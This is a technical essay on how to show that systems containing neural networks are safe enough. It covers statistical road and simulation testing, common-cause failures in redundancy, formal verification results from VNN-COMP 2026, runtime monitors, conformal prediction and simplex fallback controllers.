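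There is good evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than nearby human drivers on city streets, in the weather they have met so far. This evidence doesn't cover freeways, which Waymo excludes, or snow, which is rare in the cities it serves. Waymo also combines data from many software versions, because each release alone would have too few miles, so the record is little evidence of whether the latest version is as good as the one before it.

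The 271.3 million miles also fall far short of demonstrating the aviation target. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, they amount to about 13.6 million hours. Even with no failures, that would support a limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 200 times the aviation target. Road testing can be used to judge driverless cars because human drivers set a much easier standard, with a serious crash about every five million miles on these streets.

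A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus could set off again while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (National Highway Traffic Safety Administration [NHTSA], 2025). *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an earlier email from the regulator to Waymo, cited a letter from Austin's school district that listed 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in Austin, and the recall filing mentioned no collisions, so the fault did not show up in the crash statistics. According to the Machine Record's incident registry entry *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the regulator began examining in November 2026 whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after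 Waymo said the corrected software was in every car.

### Two channels and the failures they share

Since no practical amount of testing can directly demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹, engineers try to reach it by combining parts that each fail much more often. Suppose two channels can each detect an obstacle, and each misses it with probability 10⁻⁴. If their failures are independent, both miss it with probability 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸. Testers need only about 30,000 trials without a miss to support each channel's figure, compared with about 300 million to support 10⁻⁸ for the pair.

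The calculation depends heavily on the word "independent". Let p be the failure probability of each channel and c the share of its failures that have a cause in common with the other channel. Then:

Pr(both fail) ≈ c·p + ((1 − c)·p)²

With p at 10⁻⁴, the results are:

| Share of failures in common | Probability that both fail |
|---|---|
| none | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.01 percent | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 0.1 percent | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
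| 1 percent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 percent | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

If just one failure in a hundred is common to both channels, the pair will fail a hundred times as often as you would calculate by multiplying their separate failure probabilities. A third channel with the same weakness would not help, because the common cause would disable all three.

The 3/n rule also applies when testers try to measure the common share. To show that it is below 1 percent, they need to see about 300 failures of one channel without the other failing at the same time. At one failure in 10,000 trials, that takes three million trials. To show that it is below 0.01 percent, as a joint failure rate near 10⁻⁸ requires, they need 30,000 such failures, or 300 million trials. They would need the same number to test the pair directly. Butler and Finelli likewise concluded that nobody can establish by experiment that separately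 written versions of a program fail independently at the rates that matter.

Engineers therefore have to argue from the design that two components will fail independently. Two networks trained on the same photographs are a poor pair because any kind of pedestrian missing from the photographs is missing from both networks' training. A camera and a radar are a better pair because darkness affects the camera but hardly affects the radar. Even so, heavy rain may degrade both sensors, and the software for each may contain the same mistaken assumption about how pedestrians move.

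The error rates also depend on how the channels are combined. If either channel can apply the brakes, the car misses fewer pedestrians but brakes for the false alarms of both. Requiring both to agree, as SMIRK does, makes ghost braking rarer and missed pedestrians more common. Redundancy can reduce both errors only if the designers have another way to decide which channel is right, such as a third sensor or a runtime monitor.

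A backup can also fail unnoticed long before anyone needs it. When two failures together would cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, US rules cap the combined probability of the hidden failures at 1 in 1,000. The FAA had already warned in its 1988 circular that redundancy, or any other single design principle, is seldom enough by itself.

### From covering code to covering conditions

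Programmers can also judge whether they have tested enough by measuring structural coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run. SMIRK's four-second rule has two branches, one for shorter times to collision and one for longer, so a test at three seconds and a test at five seconds run both. If no test runs a branch, either the tests are incomplete or the program contains code that no requirement calls for.

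A tester learns almost nothing about a neural network from this coverage measure. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for the aviation companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100 percent coverage. SMIRK's detector performs the same sequence of multiplications and additions on a picture of an empty road as on a picture of a child. The numbers differ, but a coverage tool records only that the calculation took place.

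Developers have turned instead to checking that test data cover the operating domain. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the German Aerospace Center, tested on simulated encounters between aircraft, that checks the data for representativeness and completeness. The data are representative if each condition, such as the distance between the aircraft, occurs as often as specified for the operating domain. They are complete if they include the relevant combinations of conditions. The developers check representativeness first, because adding data to correct it changes the combinations.

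To measure representativeness, Stefani and colleagues divide the range of each condition into intervals and compare the intended share P of each interval with its actual share Q in the data:

D = Σ P · log(P/Q)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two match. They propose calling a value below 0.05 excellent and a value of 0.5 or more a failure, but describe these limits as engineering guidance with no regulatory force. The measure gives little weight to rare conditions, which is a weakness for safety work. Suppose dusk should make up 2 percent of the data but makes up only 0.2 percent. The divergence is then about 0.03, which counts as excellent even though nine-tenths of the dusk images are missing. The completeness check might also miss the problem, since some dusk images are present. A developer who cares about dusk has to set a separate minimum for it.

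Scenario-based testing deals with rare conditions by producing them on purpose. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in 10,000 hours of driving. Road testers who wanted to show that this situation causes an accident less than once in ten million hours would have to drive 30 million hours. In a simulator they could run the encounter 3,000 times with different speeds, distances and clothing. If the car handled every one, its failure rate in that situation would be below 1 in 1,000. Multiplied by the frequency of the situation, this gives the desired figure:

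10⁻³ per encounter × 10⁻⁴ encounters per hour = 10⁻⁷ per hour

This approach greatly reduces the testing needed, but it depends on three conditions that the 3,000 runs cannot test. The estimate of how often pedestrians step out must be accurate, the simulated encounters must resemble real ones in every way that affects the network, and someone must have thought of the scenario. Even a very dangerous scenario adds nothing to the calculated risk if it is missing from the list.

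Developers can reduce the last problem by taking scenarios from real accidents. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. In simulation, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the one who had to respond. This gives some evidence about deaths, which are too rare to measure from the road data. The first result is less impressive than it sounds, since a program that keeps to the speed limit and does not drink will avoid many of the errors that start fatal crashes. The reconstructions also cover only situations that human drivers handled badly. Most human drivers know to wait for a stopped school bus, so reconstructing their crashes would be unlikely to reveal the fault that led to Waymo's recall.

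### Certificates based on sampling

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a formal certificate based on statistical testing. They object that laws such as the EU's AI Act require acceptable risk without saying what level is acceptable or how to measure it. In their scheme, a public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of inputs. A tool called RoMA then estimates whether the system meets the limit. RoMA needs only the system's outputs, so it works on large networks and on networks whose makers keep the internals secret.

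RoMA starts with one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and if they don't, it tries to transform them so that they do. From the fitted curve, it calculates how likely a random alteration is to raise the network's confidence in a wrong answer above the limit. An extension called gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category and averages the results.

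Levy and Perl cite a comparison of RoMA's estimates with exact calculations on 300-neuron networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. The estimates were within 1 percent of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method needed hours and ran out of time on slightly larger networks.

RoMA's weak point is its reliance on a bell curve. With 1,000 altered copies and no failures, simple counting can support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 3 in 1,000. RoMA can report much smaller probabilities because it assumes that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the scores it has observed. A test on 1,000 scores can confirm that the middle of the distribution looks normal, but it has almost no data from the extreme end, where the failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption does not always hold, for instance when the alterations are random typing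 errors in a language model's input.

The averaging step has its own limit. gRoMA uses Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem about how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. For 95 percent confidence that the true value is no more than t above the estimate, the required number of inputs is:

n ≈ 1.5/t²

A margin of one percentage point takes about 15,000 inputs, which is manageable. A margin of 0.1 points takes 1.5 million, and a margin of 10⁻⁹ would take 1.5 billion billion. For very small failure rates, the theorem requires far more inputs than the 3/n rule because it does not take into account that failures are rare.

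The certificate also covers only small random alterations of inputs like those in the sample. If the sample contains only daylight images, the certificate could show that camera noise rarely causes a pedestrian detector to make mistakes, but not that the detector works at dusk. Levy and Perl also exclude deliberate attacks.

They cite aviation's 10⁻⁹ figure for flight controls as proof that quantitative limits can work for very complex systems. But aviation sets no such limits for software, so a statistical certificate for a neural network would do something that aviation engineers decided not to attempt for ordinary programs. Such a certificate is more realistic for modest targets, such as showing that noise causes a detector to fail in fewer than 1 percent of cases. The first stage of the scheme would be useful even without RoMA, because if an authority had to publish the failure rate it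 accepts, others could see whether any feasible amount of testing could confirm it.

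## Proving properties of neural networks

However many altered copies of a photograph RoMA tries, it leaves countless others untested. A formal proof can cover all of them. It establishes that for every input in a stated region, the network's output meets a stated condition. For a network f, a region R and a condition C:

f(x) satisfies C, for every x in R

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to cause an error. To make the one in the panda photograph that JASON reproduced, researchers calculated which change to each pixel would move the picture most directly towards "gibbon", and added that pattern faintly, with a weight of 0.007. The network's answer changed from panda, with 57.7 percent confidence, to gibbon, with 99.3 percent. Random noise is very unlikely to match such a pattern, so a test that samples random alterations could report a tiny failure rate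 for a picture even when a slight, calculated change would cause an error.

Developers can search for adversarial examples, but failing to find any proves little. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) reports that many networks looked robust under weak attacks but had essentially zero accuracy under stronger ones. For a single photograph, a proof of local robustness would show that the network gives the same label to every picture whose colour values all lie within a fixed distance of the original's.

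### Interval bounds

The simplest way to prove such a statement is to calculate the range of values that each step of the network can produce. Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Here is a very small network with two inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1

Suppose x₁ can be anything from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ anything from −0.1 to 0.1. Then x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and at most 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2. The same limits apply to x₁ + x₂. Both are always positive, so the ReLUs change nothing, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0.8 and 1.2. Since y = h₁ + h₂ − 1, y lies between 0.6 and 1.4. This proves that y is above 0.5 for all of the infinitely many inputs in these ranges.

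The true range of y is narrower, from 0.8 to 1.2, because x₂ cancels out when you add h₁ and h₂, leaving y = 2x₁ − 1. The interval calculation misses this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated. h₁ can be as low as 0.8 only if x₂ is 0.1, and h₂ only if x₂ is −0.1, so they cannot both be 0.8 at once. The claim y > 0.7 is therefore true, but this method cannot prove it. The claim y > 0.9 is false, since y is 0.8 when x₁ is 0.9, but the intervals alone cannot distinguish the two claims. Engineers call such a method sound but incomplete, because everything it proves is true but it cannot prove every true statement.

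### Splitting the problem

A verifier, a program that looks for such proofs, can get tighter bounds by dividing the region. If it cuts the range of x₂ in half, the lower bound on y rises from 0.6 to 0.7 in each half, which is just short of proving y > 0.7. With four slices, the lower bound is 0.75 in every slice, which completes the proof. In this method, called branch and bound, the verifier calculates bounds that need little computation, splits any piece where they are inconclusive, and continues until it has proved the property for every piece or found a counterexample.

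Slicing the inputs works only when there are few of them. Cutting each of five inputs into four slices makes 1,024 pieces. A small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and if each were cut into four slices, the number of pieces would have more than 1,800 digits.

For images, verifiers usually split on the ReLUs instead. Each ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes which of these each ReLU does, the network reduces to a linear formula, which standard methods can check quickly. When a ReLU could do either, the verifier can enclose its output between straight lines, which loses some precision, or treat the two cases separately. Treating the cases separately can produce about a million combinations for twenty undecided ReLUs and about a trillion for forty.

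Exact solvers work through these cases until none remain, so they always reach an answer given enough time. But Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Practical tools depend on avoiding most of the cases. Settling one ReLU often settles others, and a verifier that carries formulas through the network instead of plain ranges can cancel terms such as x₂.

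### Aircraft collision avoidance

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex, an exact solver, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's developers had calculated the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes. They worried that the table was too large for certified aircraft computers, so they trained 45 small networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs. It takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five options: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

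Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still fail in situations that fall between the simulated ones. On eight simple problems with a limit of four hours each, the best general-purpose solver solved only three, while Reluplex solved all eight.

The team then checked ten properties. They proved for 42 of the networks that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead. Proving another property, about a distant and much slower aircraft, took about 110 hours of computing for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. Those 41 proofs needed about 1.5 million splits in total, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ combinations that each network allows in theory.

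Reluplex also found that two of the properties were false. For one, it took 11 hours to find a counterexample in which a network's output differed from the original table, and the team planned to retrain the network. The other property stated that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated option when the other aircraft is far away and slow. It failed on 35 networks, but the team later decided that their behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The requirement itself was wrong, a validation failure that no verifier could have detected.

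### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier gains 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

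The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses branch and bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94 percent. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, and the winner often needed only about two seconds. The table also gives its results on some of the other networks.

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
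|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 categories) | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet (photographs in 200 categories) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

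The 94 percent figure makes verification look easier than it is, because almost a third of the problems came from two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. How hard a network is to verify depends on the functions it contains as well as its size. The vision transformers, image classifiers built like the networks in large language models, are nearly two thousand times smaller than VGG-16 but were much harder for the winner to verify. They contain many curved functions, which a verifier cannot split into two straight pieces as it can a ReLU. The people who supplied the transformer, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet problems had removed the pictures that were easiest to verify, so the fractions solved in those sets do not apply to ordinary pictures.

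The National Academies' 2025 report described networks of the kind used for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet as challenging for precise methods, and said that VGG-16 would require more memory-efficient ones. The new results show that verifiers can now often handle networks of this size. But each proof covers only one picture and variations close to it, and the range of variation can be extremely small. One set of problems tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. The competition's object detector, the closest equivalent to SMIRK's, is a cut-down network that takes 52 by 52 pixel images. The winner solved 66 of the 72 problems for this detector.

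Developers can make a network easier to verify by including interval bounds in the loss function during training, an approach that Kohli and colleagues helped to develop, but this makes the network less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report figures for networks trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories. One network classified 83.5 percent of the test photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0 percent would stay correct if every colour value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps classified only 57.2 percent correctly, and the proofs covered 35.5 percent. An engineer would be unlikely to accept such low accuracy in a pedestrian detector, whatever could be proved about it.

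### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs too. Eight of the thirteen tools in the competition lost points for wrong answers or missing counterexamples. The worst had 955 such penalties, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote counterexamples, while the winner had one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false claim of proof is much harder to detect. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. Those claims may have been correct, but the people who supplied the problems had removed nearly all the images with known adversarial examples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

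Rounding is another source of error. Most verifiers treat a network's calculations as exact, but the computer in a car or aircraft rounds each result, which can change the network's answer when two options have almost equal scores. Reluplex itself used rounded arithmetic, and Katz and colleagues acknowledged that it therefore could not guarantee its results. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network's code as an ordinary program and includes rounding in the analysis. It also provides 912 pieces of code, from single functions to whole networks, with known correct verdicts, so that developers can test their verifiers.

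### The specification objection

Even a flawless verifier can prove only the properties that someone has specified, and nobody can write a formula that defines what a pedestrian looks like. For a photograph, almost the only property an engineer can specify is that small changes to the image should not change its label.

Suppose a developer proves this for 1,000 photographs of pedestrians. The next pedestrian the car meets will differ from all of them by far more than a few steps of colour, so none of the proofs will apply. A person also has to supply the correct label for each photograph, because a network that mistakes a crouching child for a traffic cone may keep making that mistake under every small change in colour. The National Academies similarly argue that proofs about small disturbances are useful against deliberate attacks, but that in most applications changes such as the weather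 matter more, and a simple formula often cannot describe them.

Some components have a complete specification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) trained networks to reproduce simplified versions of the aircraft collision-avoidance tables. They ran each network on every entry in its table and stored the entries it got wrong in a small correction table, which the system consults first. The networks alone got at least 97 percent of entries right. With the correction table, the system gave the right answer for every entry, and it was almost a thousand times smaller than the original for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

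The guarantee covers only the situations listed in the table, and real aircraft are usually between them. An earlier design used formal verification to cover the space between entries, but only for fixed speeds and one time setting. The method also depends on someone having already calculated the right advice for every entry, which the network then stores in less memory. It would not work for a camera system, which needs a network because no such table exists.

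Engineers can also prove requirements that fall short of a full specification. There is no formula for the remaining life of an aircraft part, but Collins Aerospace, which supplied those problems to the competition, could require the estimate to stay within an expected range when the sensor readings are in given ranges. For a network that controls a machine, the requirement can come from physics. In another set of problems, the tools had to determine whether a controlled system that starts in a safe state will always remain in one. These proofs cover the whole range of states under consideration rather than only the areas around a few examples. Three tools solved all twelve problems, six with proofs and six with counterexamples. Such a proof is valuable evidence for a small controller, provided that the equations describe the real machine accurately. It also assumes that the machine's position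 and speed are known, whereas a car that relies on a camera must first locate pedestrians.

The most ambitious approach uses another network in place of the missing formula. In one set of problems, a generator network draws a camera image of a vehicle from five numbers: the distance to the vehicle and four that control the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single large network, so it can check the estimate for every image that the generator draws from a given range of those numbers. The winning verifier solved 20 of the 21 problems, proving 8 and finding counterexamples for 12. The National Academies call early work of this kind promising for conditions such as weather.

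This approach describes realistic changes much better than a limit on each pixel, and having only five inputs makes the proof easier. But if the generator cannot produce an image of a person lying on the road, the proof does not cover that case. Showing that the generated images match what cameras see still requires statistical testing, with all its limits.

The objection is therefore weak for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs and a table to check against, but strong for a pedestrian detector. Robustness proofs can rule out some faults in such a detector, but its developers will still need other safeguards, such as a runtime monitor, for scenes the proofs do not cover.

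### Proofs written by AI

By 2026 AI systems were writing machine-checked proofs about ordinary software. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this is one of the best uses for language models. A model may write nonsense, but a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again, so users do not need to trust the model. If this makes proofs much cheaper, developers can afford to verify far more software.

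This helps with the conventional parts of a system that contains a learned component. In SMIRK, developers could use such proofs for the code that calculates the time to collision and the code that runs the network. They could also use them for the verifier, or for a small program that checks its results, which would address the false proofs that worry the competition's organisers.

AI is already helping to build verifiers. A team at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It solved 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and received no penalties. However, having AI write a verifier is different from having it write a proof that the verifier is correct.

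AI is less certain to help prove properties of the trained network itself. An ordinary program usually works for reasons its programmer had in mind, such as a counter stopping before the end of a list, and an AI can find those reasons and turn them into a proof. A trained network's millions of parameters contain no comparable reasons, so proving something about the network mostly means calculating bounds case by case. AI may find better ways to reduce the number of cases, but the worst-case growth in that number applies to any solver, including one written by AI.

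AI-written proofs help even less with the missing specification. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a given statement, but people still have to decide whether it is the right statement. They can judge SMIRK's four-second rule by reading it. An AI could propose a definition of "pedestrian", but if that definition is itself a trained model, engineers still need a way to know whether the model is right.

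## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back safely

A proof about small changes to one photograph does not apply to the next photograph, and no test set contains everything a car or an aircraft will meet. Engineers therefore have to assume that a learned component will sometimes be wrong in use. The whole system can still be safer than the component if it catches most of the errors in time and has something safe to do instead. Suppose the component is wrong in a share e of situations, and a runtime monitor misses a share m of those errors. The monitor triggers a fallback in a share r of all situations, and the fallback fails in a share f of the cases where the system uses it. Then, roughly:

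Pr(unsafe outcome) ≈ e·m + r·f

With e at 1 percent, m at 10 percent, r at 5 percent and f at 0.1 percent, the result is about 0.1 percent, a tenth of the component's own error rate.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built the monitoring part of such a system for a neural network that finds the runway in camera images during landing. One monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and attitude, measured by navigation sensors, are within the operating domain. Another checks whether the camera image resembles the training images. The network then looks for the runway, and a last monitor checks the network's internal values for signs of an error. If any monitor raises an alarm, the system discards the network's answer. A real aircraft would then need a fallback, such as breaking off the landing.

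Each step can fail. A sensor can give a wrong position, or the written domain can leave out a condition that matters. The network can give a wrong output for an image that resembles the training images, or while its internal values look normal. A correct alarm is also useless if it comes too late for the aircraft to climb away.

### Writing down the operating domain

Dario and colleagues defined their domain partly with numbers. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway on a descent angle of 2.2 to 3.8 degrees, and four further ranges limit its sideways position, roll, pitch and yaw. The domain also requires clear daylight and exactly one runway ahead, fully visible. A monitor can check the six numbers with a few comparisons, so engineers can verify it like any other software. But the images came without weather records, and the monitor checked only the six numbers,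 so it would have accepted an aircraft in thick fog if all six were in range.

Some operating conditions are hard to check without another learned component. The National Academies give the example of a car that is allowed to drive itself only on freeways, in daytime and in good weather. Satellite positioning can confirm that the car is on a freeway, but the car may need computer vision to recognise fog, and that vision system will also make mistakes.

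Separate ranges also miss combinations, such as a landing speed that is safe only in calm weather. Experts often cannot write all of these down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from recorded operation instead. Each recorded state i gets a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which equals 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The method combines them into one score for any new state x:

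α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − αₙ(x))

If two recorded states each contribute 0.5, the score is 0.75. A new state counts as inside the domain when its score reaches a set threshold.

The team tested this on data for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, after removing one region to see which methods would wrongly accept points there. The convex hull, the tightest boundary without dents around the remaining data, accepted 54.7 percent of test points in the missing region. The new method accepted 4.2 percent, and 0.55 percent once the team had marked points there as forbidden. In a separate test, however, it accepted only 59 percent of the sampled states that were truly inside the vertical domain and 46 percent of those inside the horizontal one, because the recorded data did not cover large parts of either. More seriously, as the team acknowledges, the method finds where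 data are dense, not where operation is safe, so it would accept a risky manoeuvre that pilots fly every day.

### Recognising an unfamiliar input

An input can satisfy every written condition and still differ from the training data. The detectors that need the least computation measure simple properties of the image. Dario and colleagues followed *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) and rejected any image whose brightness, colour saturation, pixel variety or number of edges was extreme compared with the training set. Another approach is to train a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images, and treat a poor reconstruction as a warning.

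Other detectors use the network itself. The network converts each image into lists of numbers called features, and a monitor can measure how far these are from the features of training images. The runway team's last monitor stored the ranges of features that had accompanied correct detections and rejected anything outside them. A monitor can also reject answers with low confidence scores, although wrong answers often have high scores too. With video, it can check for incoherent results, such as a runway that disappears for one frame.

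The runway team tested its three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The table gives the results as percentages of all images, with the last column calculated from the other figures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
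| Unfamiliar image | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Network behaviour | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors nearly halved the undetected errors, but they also rejected 41 percent of the images. Rejecting the same share at random would have cut undetected errors to 12 percent. Of the answers that passed all three monitors, 17.7 percent were still wrong. Only the monitor of the network's behaviour did clearly better than chance. However, the team chose simple monitors to illustrate a framework, and a domain monitor is supposed to reject a forbidden approach even if the network's answer is right. Even so, the team concludes that the monitors reject too many good answers for use in safety-critical systems.

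When the team then degraded the images artificially, unfamiliarity was a poor guide to error. With moderate defocus blur, the unfamiliar-image monitor rejected every image, including the 58 percent that the network still got right. With a moderate frosted-glass effect, the network failed on 38.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught less than a sixth of these failures.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict failures directly. It compares the features of a person detector with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and treats a mismatch as a warning. They set the threshold so that the monitor would reject 5 percent of the images in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3 percent of people across all the everyday photographs and 84.5 percent in those the monitor accepted. Three standard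 novelty detectors raised the figure to only about 65 percent, though their task was harder because they were trained on successes alone. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor produced a smaller gain, from 66.1 to 71.4 percent.

According to the National Academies, novelty detection can never be perfect because a network learns only the features its training task requires. A network trained to tell lorries from cars need not represent what a lorry is carrying, so a lorry with a loose load may produce the same internal values as any other lorry. Developers can test a detector by holding back some kinds of object during training, but the result applies to future unfamiliar inputs only if they resemble the objects held back, which nobody can check before the system is in use.

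### Split conformal prediction

Instead of accepting or rejecting an answer, a system can attach a measure of uncertainty to it. Conformal prediction does this by replacing a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a guaranteed rate. Split conformal prediction, the version that needs the least computing, uses n labelled examples that the developers kept out of training, called the calibration set. For each example, a score s measures how badly the network's answer fits the truth. The developers choose an acceptable error rate a, sort the scores, and take the k-th smallest as the limit q, where the brackets mean rounding up:

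k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

For a new input x, the prediction set contains every answer y whose score is within the limit:

C(x) = {y : s(x, y) ≤ q}

Pr(the true answer is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − a

Suppose a network estimates the distance to pedestrians, and its errors on nine calibration examples are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 2.0 and 3.2 metres. For an error rate of 20 percent, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 2.0 metres. When the network estimates 30 metres, the system therefore reports 28 to 32. The new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten errors, so it has an 80 percent chance of being among the eight smallest. This holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the intervals will then be wide.

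For an error rate of 5 percent, k would be 9.5 rounded up to 10, but there are only nine errors. *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference* (2025) points out that the only way to meet the guarantee is then to include every possible answer. An informative guarantee at error rate a needs at least 1/a − 1 calibration examples, which is 19 for 5 percent, 999,999 for one in a million, and about a billion for aviation's 10⁻⁹. With the minimum number, q is the largest error in the calibration set, so one extreme case determines the width of every interval.

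Even a million examples give less assurance than the formula suggests, because the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have drawn. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution of the true success rate for a particular set. With 999,999 independent examples and a target error rate of one in a million, that distribution implies about a 37 percent chance that the true error rate is above the target, and a 5 percent chance that it is above three in a million. The 5 percent result is equivalent to the 3/n rule from statistical testing.

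The guarantee is also an average over cases, so coverage can be much lower in some conditions. If a tenth of driving takes place at dusk and the rest in daylight, intervals that contain the true distance 99 percent of the time in daylight and 59 percent at dusk still achieve 95 percent overall.

The mathematics also assumes that the calibration examples and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A new kind of weather breaks this assumption, and so does video. A camera that takes ten pictures a second collects a million in 28 hours, but they show far fewer than a million independent situations. The National Academies want calibration data to match the conditions of use as closely as possible. They also note that a car can observe a pedestrian's actual path within seconds of predicting it, so it can keep correcting its uncertainty estimates as it drives.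 These corrections do not help with pedestrians the car never detected.

A system can respond to uncertainty before resorting to an emergency fallback. If a car cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the National Academies suggest that it slow down and move closer, turn up its headlights at night, and leave a very wide margin if the object is unfamiliar and might move.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

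The simplex architecture is the standard design for the handover. It pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simple, verifiable one, and a decision module chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to try out new controllers on dangerous machinery and to update running control software. *GURU* (2026) credits the design to a 2001 paper by Sha and cites later work on aircraft flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* explains that the design aims to limit what the learned controller may do, so that engineers need not verify it fully.

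The decision module has to switch while the backup can still rescue the situation. For a car with an obstacle ahead, the last safe moment depends on its speed v, the delay t before the brakes act, and the braking rate b:

minimum distance = v·t + v²/(2b)

At 20 metres per second, with a half-second delay and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. On ice, where it might brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 210. A decision module that assumes a dry road would switch to the fallback 160 metres too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies knowledge of these recoverable states as the limiting factor in the design. An engineer who is unsure of them has to make the module switch early, which reduces the time the learned controller is in use.

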